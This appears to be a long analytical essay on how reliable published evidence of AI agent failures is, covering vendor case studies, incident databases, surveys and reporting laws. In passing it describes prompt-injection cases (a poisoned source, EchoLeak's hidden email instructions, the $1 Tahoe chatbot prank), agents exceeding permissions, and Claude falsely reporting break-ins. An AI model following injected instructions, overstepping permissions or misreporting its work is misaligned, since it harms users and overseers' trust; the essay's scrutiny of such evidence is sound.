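Radware, which sells protection against such failures, gives no source for any of this. It names no client and never says whether BrightMart is a real company. The subtitle, "A Cautionary Tale", hints that the story is invented but doesn't say so. The story itself gives more reason for doubt. It leaves out where BrightMart is based, the name of its chief executive and the amount of the cancellation fees. BrightMart also suffers four different textbook failures within months, which Radware ties to a published list of the main risks of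 AI agents. Thousands of cancelled orders would also have annoyed many suppliers, any of whom could have talked to a reporter.

Yet Radware's BrightMart story looks more like a report of a real incident than Mandiant's account does. It gives the company's name, a year, a quotation from the chief executive and an exact number of orders, while Mandiant doesn't name its client. Radware then writes that "BrightMart isn't alone", as if the chain were one real company among many. If someone summarised the episode as "a retailer's inventory agent issued 4,200 needless orders overnight", readers couldn't tell from the summary that the chain wasn't real. The episode could easily be listed beside the accounting agent in a collection of incidents, and it would probably be the most memorable one there.

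Forcepoint, whose warning about runaway bills TechRadar repeated, based part of its work on a clearly labelled simulation. According to SC Media's *Simulation highlights OWASP LLM Top 10 risk of unbounded consumption*, a research agent read a poisoned source that kept suggesting new topics, and it made 500 tool calls at a simulated cost of $10. With limits in place, the agent made one call, at a simulated cost of two cents. Forcepoint chose both the 500-call maximum and the price per call, so the $10 total followed from its assumptions. The firm told SC Media that it had not yet seen this scenario in the real world.

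TechRadar's article doesn't mention the simulation or the $10. According to its headline, readers' agents "may have been let loose and run up huge spending costs". Forcepoint's researcher argued that costs could be far higher without the cap, and she may well be right. But a reader of the headline would think Forcepoint had found companies with huge bills.

### What the firms see and what they sell

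Most of these pages promote something the reader can buy. Radware calls its checklist of precautions "vendor-neutral", but the last item is to consider third-party security products, and a button for contacting Radware's sales staff follows. Zscaler lists the name under which its platform detects the malicious pages. Mandiant ended its March edition by inviting readers to hire its consultants.

Security firms can reasonably answer suspicion about their case studies by pointing out that nobody else sees inside so many companies. Sophos (2026) drew on a customer base of more than 625,000 organisations for its annual report on AI and security. Google's researchers could connect thefts of AI access at separate companies to the criminals who resell it, which a single victim could not have done from its own bill. One such service, Jet Night, charged about $60 a month for access that would cost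 $100 to $250 from a legitimate seller, according to Help Net Security. The researchers inferred from the price that it could only make money with stolen keys. Jet Night had also announced several outages to its customers, probably because victims had noticed the thefts and cancelled the keys.

Confidentiality is a fair reason not to name clients. A bank that expected its mistakes to be published would wait longer to call for help, or show the investigators less. But a firm could withhold the client's name and still publish the month of the incident, the model and a few lines of the log with identifying details removed. It could also ask the client to let an auditor confirm the bill. If BrightMart is invented, Radware had no client to protect and could easily have said that the company was fictional.

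Security firms sometimes make AI sound less frightening than they could. Sophos found that evidence of entirely new kinds of attack "remains limited rather than absent". In its March edition, Mandiant described a client whose leaders worried about thieves stealing their AI model, although the company used somebody else's. The weaknesses Mandiant found were often plain design flaws. In one case, developers had stored chat histories in the browser. Such findings are more believable than warnings about unstoppable agents, but the firms still have a commercial interest in reporting them because they also sell help with ordinary security problems.

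Incident counts need as much care as accounts of single incidents. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, by the data security company Cyera, sorts 137 incidents of real-world damage by type. The chart gives 10 cases of financial harm, but the text gives 19. A figure quoted from Cyera for how often agents lose money could therefore be wrong by nearly a factor of two, even if every incident happened as described.

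### Which cases the firms leave out

*A tale of two cybers* (Maschmeyer, Deibert and Lindsay, 2020) compared public reports from security firms with those from independent research centres to study which cases each chose to cover. The reports were about hacking, not AI agents. According to iGuRu (2020), a Greek technology news site, only 82 of the 629 commercial reports dealt with threats to civil society, such as attacks on activists, and only 22 made them the main subject. Most of the independent centres' reports were about such threats.

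The researchers attribute the gap to security firms looking for threats to customers who can pay, and then publishing only some of what they find. They conclude that commercial reporting functions "as much as advertising as intelligence". Cybersecurity Dive, covering the study, pointed out that this hurts smaller companies that can't afford private briefings and rely on public reports.

The 13% doesn't prove bias by itself, because nobody knows what share of all attacks hit civil society. If that share is also 13%, the firms' coverage is about right. The case for bias therefore also depends on the comparison with independent centres and on three case studies in which the researchers traced how firms had reported on particular operations. The centres are selective too. Deibert directs one of them, the Citizen Lab in Toronto, which specialises in attacks on civil society. But they don't need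 to be representative to support the finding, because they kept uncovering serious attacks that the firms seldom wrote about.

Firms may also consider whom a report would embarrass. *The rise of responsible behavior*, by Yoffe, Matania and Sommer, examines how Western firms report on Western hackers and describes a balance between corporate interests and national security. A security firm owned by a cloud provider could face a similar choice when an agent fails on that provider's cloud.

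The same selection probably affects reports about agents. A financial company with a sudden $50,000 bill can afford an investigation, and the story is dramatic enough to publish. A small shop will not hire Mandiant to investigate a loss that builds slowly, so published cases are likely to overrepresent attacks, large clients and sudden bills.

### Claims that outsiders disputed

A university partner doesn't guarantee good evidence either. *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, April 2025) claimed that AI drove 80% of ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand money. Two of its four authors were from the MIT Sloan School of Management and two from Safe Security, a security vendor. *When Ransomware Meets AI* (Sivesind, September 2025) gave the figure as 80.83% of 2,800 incidents and said that it "isn't theoretical".

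Security researchers discredited the paper in the autumn, after reading it closely. Gooding (2025) reported that the paper cited warnings from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, as evidence, although none of them mentioned AI. In a post quoted in Pixel Envy's *MIT Sloan Quietly Shelves A.I. Ransomware Study*, Kevin Beaumont, who investigates break-ins, said that investigators' data still pointed to stolen passwords and unpatched devices. Another researcher, Marcus Hutchins, mocked the paper's methods, according to TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward*. Techzine reported that MIT took the paper down and announced a revised version.

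The 2,800 attacks may all have happened, but the label "AI-driven" was the weak point, and the two decimal places made that label look like the result of a measurement. Counts of agent failures have the same weakness when the cause is disputed, as it was at Meta and Amazon. Other industry evidence also contradicts the claim. When Google Cloud announced *M-Trends 2026*, Mandiant's annual report on break-ins, it wrote that the vast majority of successful intrusions still came from basic human and systemic failures.

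Beaumont could challenge the ransomware paper because he had seen many such attacks himself. Few outsiders had comparable experience in November 2025, when Anthropic reported that spies had used Claude to carry out 80% to 90% of the hands-on work in a large hacking campaign. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, replied that people who wanted to regulate open AI models out of existence were scaring the public with "dubious studies". Anthropic then updated its report to state "high confidence" in its attribution of the campaign, according to PYMNTS's *3 Things CFOs Can Learn From How Hackers Are Orchestrating Agentic AI*.

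This exchange gave readers little new evidence. LeCun attacked Anthropic's motives, but he was starting an AI company and had interests of his own. Anthropic's update was about who the spies were, so a reader could accept it and still doubt how much of the work Claude had done. The most persuasive part of the report is unflattering to Claude, which sometimes told the spies that it had broken into a system when the logs showed no break-in. A company trying only to make its model sound formidable would probably have left that out.

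*A New Risk Profile for a New Kind of System*, by the risk consultancy Kroll, has since cited the campaign as one of two incidents that demonstrated the dangers of agents "in practice". Kroll may be right to take the campaign seriously, but it uses Anthropic's own name for it, GTG-1002, and a reader who finds the case in both places should not count it as two independent reports.

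## Surveys, incident databases and retellings

An incident database can prevent some double counting by gathering every report of an event into one entry. Human editors maintain the AI Incident Database, while language models do most of the work for the OECD's monitor. Both rely on what others have published and do not repeat the investigation.

### How a case gets in

The AI Incident Database invites anyone to submit a case, even if they aren't sure it qualifies. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) tells editors to look for a specific event, an AI system that helped cause it, actual harm or a near miss, and at least one source that supports the essential facts.

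Editors check that an entry matches its sources, but they don't have to establish whether the sources are right. The guide describes the contents as publicly documented allegations, and the wording is correspondingly cautious. For example, the AI Incident Database still uses "reportedly" for Operator's purchase of the eggs, although OpenAI admitted it.

The database's rules usually exclude attack demonstrations that harmed nobody and failures that occur only in tests. Rein Security's attack on the retailer's shopping assistant would probably count as an "issue", the database's term for a danger that hasn't yet led to known harm.

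The OECD's monitor starts from the news. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes the main steps:

1. A news service called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day, groups them into events and passes on those that involve AI.
2. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4o mini and then GPT-4o, sort these events. An event that led to actual harm is an incident, and one that could plausibly lead to harm is a hazard.
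3. The models also label each article separately, and the event takes the most common label.
4. Another OpenAI model, o3-mini, writes a title and summary from three of the articles and helps to merge entries about similar events.

The OECD states that it does not verify the articles, and none of these steps requires a person to read one.

The automatic method produces far more entries. In 2024 the AI Incident Database held just over 750 incidents, according to *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024). The OECD gives two figures for its own output, around 10 and around 30 incidents and hazards a day. Even at the lower rate, it would add 750 entries in less than three months.

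### Three tests, two incidents

The OECD's monitor lists Anthropic's office shop under the title *AI Chatbot Mismanages Store, Causes Financial Loss and Chaos*. The AI-generated summary lists more than $200 in losses, unauthorised giveaways and "price manipulation", a phrase that Anthropic's report does not use. Employees had talked the agent into discounts, but in a list of the agent's own failures, the phrase suggests that the agent rigged its prices. Someone searching the monitor for price-fixing could therefore find this case by mistake.

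The entry counts as an incident because the shop lost real money, which the monitor treats as harm to property. The OECD's definition makes no exception for experiments. But Anthropic set up the shop to find out what would go wrong and accepted the risk of a loss.

A second entry, the OECD's *AI-Run Vending Machines Suffer Financial Losses and Manipulation in Real-World Trials*, is also classed as an incident. It combines the newsroom trial with Anthropic's office machines and reports losses of over $1,000.

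The OECD's *Microsoft's AI Agents in Simulated Marketplace Fall for Scams and Show Vulnerabilities* classifies the simulated marketplace as a hazard. Of the 12 articles behind this entry, the models labelled seven as hazards, four as background information and one as an incident. They labelled a TechCrunch article as background information, but a repost of it with the same headline as a hazard. The article labelled an incident was from Yahoo Tech, with a headline about agents spending all their fake money on scams, which the model treated as realised financial harm even though it took place in a simulation.

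Each event is assigned its most common label, so its category depends partly on how journalists wrote about it. If most outlets had used Yahoo's angle, the simulation would probably have been classified as an incident too.

Any count depends on whether it includes entries labelled as hazards. These three entries contain two incidents, or three cases if the hazard is included. None describes a failure in ordinary trading, because all three cover tests that companies set up. Both incidents come from one project, so they are weak evidence that the problem is widespread.

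A count of the OECD's hazard entries will include vendors' opinions. The OECD's *Rubrik Research Warns of Security Gaps* records a security company's forecast about agents as a hazard, although nothing had happened. Another entry, *AI Agent Deployment Drives Surge in API Security Incidents* (2026), comes from an industry report in which 32% of organisations had breaches involving APIs, the connections programs use to exchange data. The title attributes the surge to agents, but the explanation under it describes AI's involvement as indirect.

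### The car that nobody bought for $1

In December 2023 Chris Bakke tested the chatbot on the website of a Chevrolet dealership in Watsonville, California. He told it to agree with anything the customer said, and it agreed to sell a new Tahoe, a large SUV, for $1. It called the deal "a legally binding offer – no takesies backsies", according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 622*.

No sale took place. Upworthy's *Prankster tricks a GM chatbot* reported that the dealership didn't honour the offer and shut the chatbot down after the story spread. The database's title accurately describes the chatbot as agreeing to sell the car, but the headlines of the eight reports collected under it differ. Some use "agrees to sell", one uses "allegedly sold" and another uses "sells". One headline values the Tahoe at $76,000 and another at $81,000.

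Companies that sell protection for shop chatbots have since retold the story. Centuri's *AI Security for E-Commerce* moves it to mid-2024, reduces the car's value to $60,000 and doesn't name Chevrolet. This is almost certainly the same event, but a reader could easily count it as a second one. Alhena's *Prompt Injection in the Wild* keeps the $76,000 and puts "agreed" in quotation marks. It uses the case to show that shoppers can trick a chatbot into giving unauthorised discounts, although Bakke never got one.

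Someone adding up losses could enter this case as $59,999, $75,999 or $80,999, depending on the version. The dealership lost nothing on the car.

A less famous case probably did cost a dealer money. According to the OECD's AI-generated summary, *BMW Toronto AI Chatbot Offers Incorrect Buy-Back Price, Causing Customer Harm* (2026), a BMW dealership's chatbot in Toronto offered to buy a customer's car for what he still owed on his loan, which was too much. The dealership withdrew the offer but honoured it after press coverage. If the summary is right, this is a much better example of a pricing failure than the $1 Tahoe, because the offer was a mistake rather than a prank and the dealership eventually stood by it.

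### What the surveys asked

Surveys can cover failures that never made the news, because a manager can answer without naming the company. In SailPoint's *AI agents* (2025), 80% of organisations reported that agents had taken unintended actions. SailPoint sells software that controls access to company systems, and it commissioned the survey from the research firm Dimensional Research. The 353 respondents all had security responsibilities at companies with at least 1,000 employees.

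SailPoint's survey asked respondents what their company's agents had done "beyond its intended scope". Only 20% answered that their agents had never performed an unintended action, and SailPoint counted everyone else as reporting one. The other answers ranged from revealing access credentials (23%) to "Utilized the internet" (26%), which many companies would consider harmless. The list had no "don't know" option, although only 52% of respondents said their company could track all the data its agents used.

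In SailPoint's survey, 16% chose "Ordered something", the answer closest to an unauthorised order. Its examples were "supply chain" and "got phished", so it could cover both an unwanted delivery of parts and a fraud. SailPoint didn't ask how many orders there were or what they cost.

Only 82% of the companies surveyed used agents. SailPoint probably put the question only to those companies, in which case the 80% is about 66% of all the companies surveyed.

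SailPoint also strengthened the claim within its own report. It asked respondents about "unintended" actions but called them "unauthorized" in the conclusion. In the key findings, it applied the 80% figure to "accessing and sharing inappropriate data", although only 33% of respondents reported inappropriate access and 31% inappropriate sharing. Another headline figure, that 96% see agents as a growing threat, includes the 30% who answered "No, but they will be in the future". Readers can find these problems because SailPoint published the questions and full results, which many vendors don't do.

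Even a perfectly worded version of this question would reveal little about how often agents fail. If a company's agents carry out 16,000 tasks a year and each task has a 1 in 10,000 chance of going wrong, the company has about an 80% chance of seeing at least one failure that year. A survey of such companies would produce SailPoint's headline, even though their agents rarely fail.

The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit, published a similar survey in April 2026, with 445 responses. Zenity, which sells security software for agents, paid for it and helped to write the questions. The Alliance's *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026) reports that agents had exceeded their permissions at 53% of organisations. The Alliance's *Enterprise AI Security Starts with AI Agents* (2026) adds that they did so "occasionally or sometimes". Only 8% of respondents said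 it never happened, and on that basis Zenity's chief executive called violations "routine for 9 in 10 organizations".

In the same survey, 47% reported a security incident involving an agent in the past year. Five days later, the Cloud Security Alliance's *82% of Enterprises Have Unknown AI Agents in Their Environments* (2026) gave 65% for agent-related incidents. That survey had 418 responses, and a different vendor, Token Security, paid for it and helped write the questions. The Alliance ran the two surveys a few months apart and each asked about the previous year, so the periods they covered mostly overlapped. A sudden rise in incidents therefore probably doesn't explain the gap. The questions or the respondents probably differed.

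Another odd result in Token's survey is that no respondent reported an incident without material business impact. Across several hundred companies, some incidents were probably harmless, so either respondents counted only the serious ones or the questionnaire made trivial ones hard to report. *AI Agent Incidents*, by the security company Kiteworks, then made a stronger claim than the survey had, describing the incidents as "caused by" agents rather than "agent-related".

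VentureBeat's 2026 survey separated confirmed incidents from near misses, so readers can see how a broad definition affects the results. By contrast, in a survey of 750 IT leaders by the software company AvePoint, 88.4% reported an agent-related breach, according to Enterprise DNA.

| Survey | What counted | Share of organisations |
|---|---|---|
| VentureBeat | Confirmed security incident | 18% |
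| VentureBeat | Confirmed incident or near miss | 54% |
| Zenity and the Cloud Security Alliance | Security incident involving an agent, past year | 47% |
| Token and the Cloud Security Alliance | Agent-related incident, past year | 65% |
| SailPoint | Any unintended action, at any time | 80% |
| AvePoint | Agent-related security breach, past year | 88.4% |

VentureBeat's figure triples when it includes near misses, although the companies and their answers are the same. The highest figure in the table is for "breaches", which should be rarer than unintended actions. The figures range from 18% to 88%, so a company can't learn much from them about how worried to be.

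### How one answer becomes $10 billion

When a survey asks about money, a single unchecked answer can also produce an enormous national total, as Florêncio and Herley (2011) showed in *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys*. If one person in a survey of 1,000 claims to have lost $50,000 and nobody else reports a loss, the average loss is $50. Multiplied by 200 million adults, that makes $10 billion.

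Exaggerations and understatements don't cancel out, because nobody can report a loss below zero. Someone who lost $100 can understate it by at most $100 but overstate it by any amount. In a 2006 US government survey of identity theft, the researchers discarded two of about 5,000 answers. Those two would have added $37.3 billion to the estimated total loss, roughly tripling it.

A single extreme answer could also distort a survey of losses from AI. If the unnamed client with the $500 million bill had answered a survey of 400 companies, it would have added $1.25 million to the average loss. Any estimate for the whole economy based on that average would then have relied partly on the consultant's story.

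Percentages like SailPoint's don't have this weakness, since each company counts once however much it lost. But two other problems that Florêncio and Herley describe still apply. One is that victims may be more willing to reply. Suppose 10% of companies have had an agent failure, and half of these answer the survey but only a tenth of the others do. The survey will put the failure rate among companies at about 36%.

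The other is that mistaken answers can outnumber true reports of rare events. If one company in 1,000 has had an agent place a ruinous order, but one respondent in 100 reports one by mistake, false reports will outnumber true ones by ten to one. A larger survey wouldn't help, because the number of false reports would grow in proportion.

### What 20 published failures can mean

Published cases leave the failure rate just as uncertain, even when every case is true, because the number published also depends on the share of failures that someone publishes. Suppose businesses use a million agents and 20 failures are published in a year. The failure rate could be 0.01%, with one failure in five published, or 1%, with one in 500 published.

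| Failure rate | Failures in a million deployments | Share published | Published failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 500 | 2,000 | 1% | 20 |
| 1 in 5,000 | 200 | 10% | 20 |
| 1 in 50,000 | 20 | 100% | 20 |

The highest of the three rates is a hundred times the lowest, and reading the 20 reports more carefully won't show which is right. The lowest is the least likely, because it would be right only if every company noticed and published all its failures. Choosing between the other two requires an estimate of how many failures stay private. Comparing the two databases won't provide that estimate, because both rely heavily on the press and will tend to miss the same cases.

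Trends are also hard to interpret. If the number of published failures rises from 20 to 40 in a year, agents may have become twice as likely to fail. But if the number of deployments tripled and companies published the same share of failures, the failure rate fell by a third. Companies may also have become more willing to publish failures, as OpenAI did in September 2026.

Changes in how the databases work can also look like trends. The OECD changed its method in November 2024 and has been relabelling older entries, so a rise or fall around that date may come from that change. Its monitor adds articles to an event for only four days, and the OECD warns that later articles will probably be listed as separate events. A story that stays in the news for months, like the Medicare breach, could therefore be counted several times. The AI Incident Database avoids this by adding later lawsuits and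 investigations to the original incident.

Atherton and McGregor warn researchers not to treat incident counts as safety rates without knowing how much each system is used. They also expect the database to overrepresent wealthy countries, prominent companies and spectacular events. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* measures only how media coverage divides among 14 themes. A theme's share can grow because journalists have lost interest in the others, even if the number of failures stays the same.

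A count of well-documented cases gives a minimum number of failures, and one solid case shows that a kind of failure can happen. To estimate a rate, a survey could ask each company how many orders its agents placed last year, how many of those nobody had approved, and how many of the unapproved orders it had disclosed to anyone outside the company. The disclosure answers would also help show which row of the table is closest to the truth.

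## Who can check a report, and what the law requires

Suppose a small retailer's AI agent orders $5,000 of stock that nobody approved, and the retailer publishes an account of it. Outsiders can check the account if it includes the right records or if they can get them elsewhere. The law is little help to them, because the main rules on reporting AI incidents deal with deaths and disasters. None of those in force in the EU, California or the UK would require anyone to report this order.

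### What a checkable report contains

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) sets out what investigators need to find the cause of an agent's failure. The cause may lie in how developers built the agent, in the situation it faced, or in a mistake it made in noticing, understanding, deciding or acting. The table applies the paper's advice to wrong prices and orders, and adds some items that readers need more than investigators do, such as how the publisher chose the case.

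| Item | What it should include | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Model and version | The exact model, its settings and recent changes to the scaffold | The agent caused it |
| Instructions | The full wording, including any profit target or stock level | The agent caused it |
| Permissions | The accounts, cards and prices the agent could use, and any limits | It happened as described; the agent caused it |
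| Log | What the agent read, wrote and did, with times | It happened as described; the agent caused it |
| Approval record | Who approved what, when, and what they saw on the screen | It happened as described |
| Transaction | The order, the invoice and the payment | It happened |
| Other party's confirmation | The supplier's or customer's own record of the deal | It happened; it happened as described |
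| Choice of case | How many orders the agent placed, how many went wrong, and why the publisher picked this one | It is common |

The retailer's invoice and bank statement would show that somebody bought the stock, but an employee could have ordered it from the same account. The log would show whether the agent placed the order. Even if it did, the order might have been authorised. If the owner had told the agent to keep 200 units on the shelf and only 20 were left, the agent may have been following that instruction.

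Ezell and colleagues also want developers to keep details of the shopping cart before, during and after an agent uses it. Those records could have settled who added the four cartons of eggs to Matt Smith's order.

The cause of a failure is usually the hardest part of a report to check. Ezell and colleagues cite EchoLeak, a weakness in the office assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot. Security researchers showed that an email with hidden instructions could make the assistant reveal confidential data, and Microsoft fixed the problem. The public notices explain what the attack did. But without the log, outsiders can't tell whether the model wrongly treated the hidden text as a request from the user or identified it as suspicious but followed it anyway, and those two faults may need different fixes.

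Logs may also be deleted before anyone checks them. In 2025, Ezell and colleagues noted that Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and they suggested keeping logs longer when an agent can buy things from a user's accounts. OpenAI took about three months to discover that its research model had spent someone else's test currency. If a retailer took that long to discover a problem and kept its logs for only 30 days, the relevant log would already be gone.

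People outside a company who find faults in its AI systems also need some protection. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, proposes a standard form for reporting flaws, so that recipients can reproduce the problem. It also calls on AI companies to promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow agreed rules. For legal reasons, Rein Security withheld the name of the retailer whose shopping assistant it had tested, so a similar promise from retailers might make such tests easier to check.

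The last row of the table is probably the easiest to provide and the one publishers most often leave out. A retailer could write that its agent placed 4,100 orders last year, including three that nobody had approved, without revealing anything about its suppliers or prices.

### What Reuters could confirm

Journalists can check a report if they can get the records behind it. In October 2026 Snorre Fagerland, a researcher at the security company NorForge, reported that a Chinese-speaking hacker had used AI agents to break into websites belonging to more than 100 companies. He had watched the hacker through Cairn, an AI platform that some hackers had accidentally left open to the internet. Fagerland did not name the victims, but according to The Business Times' *AI agents targeted 1,200 websites and compromised more than 100*, Reuters went through the hacker's Cairn activity itself, identified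 the victims and asked them for comment.

Deere, which makes farm equipment, told Reuters that it had taken action after the incident and had no sign that anyone had accessed sensitive information. SharkNinja, which makes home appliances, said the hack had hit a separate site that held only product support information. Two smaller businesses also acknowledged break-ins. The engine manufacturer Cummins said only that it was investigating a report about a website run by one of its vendors. The other victims in the data did not reply.

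Most of the more than 100 entries on the list are probably genuine, even though companies confirmed only four. Companies don't invent break-ins at their own websites, and these four were in the same records as all the others. Reuters could not establish how much data the hacker had taken. The companies said they had lost little, but this is weaker evidence than their admissions, because a company would want to say so whether or not it was true.

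The victims could confirm that someone had broken in, but they had little basis for saying that an AI agent had done nearly all the work. The evidence for that was in the Cairn records, which Reuters had seen.

A reporter with the retailer's log could use the same method and phone the supplier. But Reuters had records to work from only because the hackers were careless, and that doesn't help a reporter check a security firm's account of an unnamed client.

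### What the Air Canada tribunal decided

A customer who loses money can also take the company to a court or tribunal, which examines evidence from both sides and usually publishes its decision. The best-known example is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims.

In November 2022, after his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days. Air Canada's policy did not allow applications after travel, and the airline refused to pay him the difference.

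Moffatt had a screenshot, and an Air Canada employee had conceded in writing that the chatbot had used "misleading words". The tribunal found that he had reasonably relied on the chatbot's answer. It rejected the airline's argument that it could not be liable for the chatbot's information, finding that the airline was responsible for everything on its website. Air Canada had to pay him C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

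This is excellent evidence that the event happened as Moffatt described it. But the tribunal never examined why the chatbot gave the wrong answer. Air Canada provided no information about the kind of system it used, and the tribunal didn't need any, since a company can be liable for a misleading statement whatever produced it. The tribunal also had no reason to ask how many other customers had received the same answer.

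The chatbot only answered questions, and it may not have used a language model at all, since the conversation took place around the time ChatGPT came out. The case is therefore more useful as a guide to who pays for a chatbot's mistake than as an early example of an AI agent failing, which is how people often cite it. The public would probably never have heard of the mistake if Moffatt hadn't kept a screenshot and pursued a claim worth a few hundred dollars.

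### Evaluators inside the labs

Since the autumn of 2026, some outside evaluators have had much deeper access to AI labs than any journalist. In October Anthropic gave six employees of METR, a nonprofit, company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's approval. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic can require narrow redactions, but METR can object to them in public. Evaluators on Anthropic's lowest tier of access need the company's approval to publish.

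*Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, in the Indian Express, carried a Reuters report that, as recently as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were both seeking strict editorial control over what the evaluators published. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports.

On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with METR and three other organisations. One of them, Apollo Research, tests whether models might secretly work against their developers. Its terms, quoted by the blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, give a team of six people four months inside the company:

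- OpenAI may ask for redactions of confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable.
- Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently.
- If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can tell readers so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

The right to point out a gap is valuable because it lets readers know that something is missing. Critics still found the access too narrow. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, complained that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI answered that embedded evaluations have no agreed standards yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

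Even generous access doesn't guarantee a thorough check. When two METR staff and another researcher investigated the Hugging Face break-in, they had six days on site and so much material that they left a lot of the analysis to AI agents. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reported that they acknowledged these agents had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". Mother Jones has a conflict of interest too, and disclosed that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI.

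None of these arrangements would let an evaluator check the retailer's $5,000 order. Anthropic doesn't give METR access to customer data, and OpenAI's first assessments focus on models "during training and internal use". An evaluator might find that a model tends to ignore spending limits, but it could not confirm that the model had done so in a particular shop.

Anthropic's other partner, the consultancy Accenture, works more closely with ordinary businesses. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that Accenture will bring its knowledge of how companies use AI to tests of Anthropic's models. But Accenture earns money by helping those companies deploy AI, so it is not a disinterested judge of whether deployments go well.

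The labs may soon see less of their customers' logs. In November 2026 Anthropic introduced a system that lets business customers store the prompts and responses from its most capable models on their own cloud services, where they must be kept for 30 days. Metz reports in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* that software scans the stored data for signs of sophisticated attacks and alerts both the customer and Anthropic, but Anthropic can't read the data. The software would be unlikely to flag a business mistake such as an unwanted order for stock, because it would not look like an attack. OpenAI is testing a way to hide prompts from itself even while its models are processing them.

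Deleting logs after 30 days protects customers' privacy, and many customers asked for it. But when a retailer blames the model for an order, the vendor may have no record to check the claim against. The retailer would have to save the log itself before the 30 days run out.

### Reporting rules and the $5,000 order

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide "high-risk" AI systems to report serious incidents to national authorities. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists what counts as a serious incident: death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. Companies have two days to report a disruption of infrastructure, ten days to report a death and fifteen days to report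 the rest.

The retailer's order would fall outside the rule because an unwanted $5,000 delivery is hardly serious harm to property, and because the high-risk category covers uses such as hiring and credit scoring, not ordering stock. The rule also has little practical effect yet. Article 73 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone the high-risk rules it depends on until 2 December 2027 for most high-risk uses and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery.

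California's law, SB 53, is already in force, but it applies only to developers of the most powerful models. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Sidhu and colleagues list four such incidents:

- Someone gains access to a model's weights, the numbers that make up the model, or changes or steals them, and this causes death or injury.
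- A catastrophic risk leads to actual harm.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its own developer to get around controls, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

The law sets the property damage threshold for catastrophic risk at more than $1 billion, which is the value of 200,000 of the retailer's orders. The deception clause doesn't require any harm to have happened, but it would not cover an agent that hid a $5,000 purchase from a shopkeeper, because the shopkeeper isn't the developer and the risk isn't catastrophic. New York has adopted the same definition.

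The UK authorities for competition, financial services, data protection and communications said in a joint statement that existing law applies to agents. A firm remains responsible for what its agent does, as Lewis Silkin's *Digital Regulators Looking At Agentic Commerce* (2026) explains. The law firm advises retailers to record what their agents did, what permissions they had and which organisation was responsible for each step. Those records would make a report much easier to check, but the retailer would not have to publish them.

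| Rule | Must anyone report the order? | To whom do reports go? | Would the public see one? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | No | National authorities | Not routinely |
| California's SB 53 | No | Office of Emergency Services | Only as part of an anonymised yearly summary |
| UK regulators' statement | No | Nobody, unless a regulator investigates | Only if a regulator publishes its action |

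The UK answer could be different if the retailer's agent had misled shoppers as well as wasting the owner's money. According to Downes, in *I'm a consumer rights expert*, the Competition and Markets Authority holds a retailer responsible even when another company designed the agent, and the retailer could face a fine of up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. An investigation would probably produce better evidence than a voluntary case study, but only serious cases would interest a regulator.

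A contract could fill part of the gap. The National Law Review guide also recommends terms covering changes to the model or its features. With those terms, the retailer might learn that the vendor had updated the model the day before the order. Readers would learn this only if the retailer published it.

Lawsuits can reveal more than reporting rules do. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face break-in as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. OpenAI had published 19 cases by mid-October. The two figures may be based on different definitions, so they don't prove that OpenAI hid 61 cases. If the lawsuit goes ahead, the court may see records that no reporting rule would have made public.

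### What banks and card companies know

If the retailer paid by card and asked for the money back, the bank would collect the date, the amount, the retailer's complaint and the supplier's response. These records are good evidence that a purchase happened, though outsiders rarely see them.

Disputing a purchase with the bank is a poor way to find out whether an AI agent disobeyed its instructions. Kiplinger compares an agent to a person you have given your credit card to. If that person buys the wrong thing, the bank still treats the purchase as authorised. A bank can therefore reject a claim without checking the agent's instructions, so a rejection doesn't show that the agent followed them.

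In the UK, Downes found it unclear whether the usual card protections would apply to purchases made inside an AI platform or after an AI recommendation. One of these protections, Section 75, lets shoppers claim from their credit card company for items costing £100 to £30,000. But if a supplier delivers exactly what an agent ordered, the supplier has done nothing wrong, so it is hard to see what the buyer could claim for.

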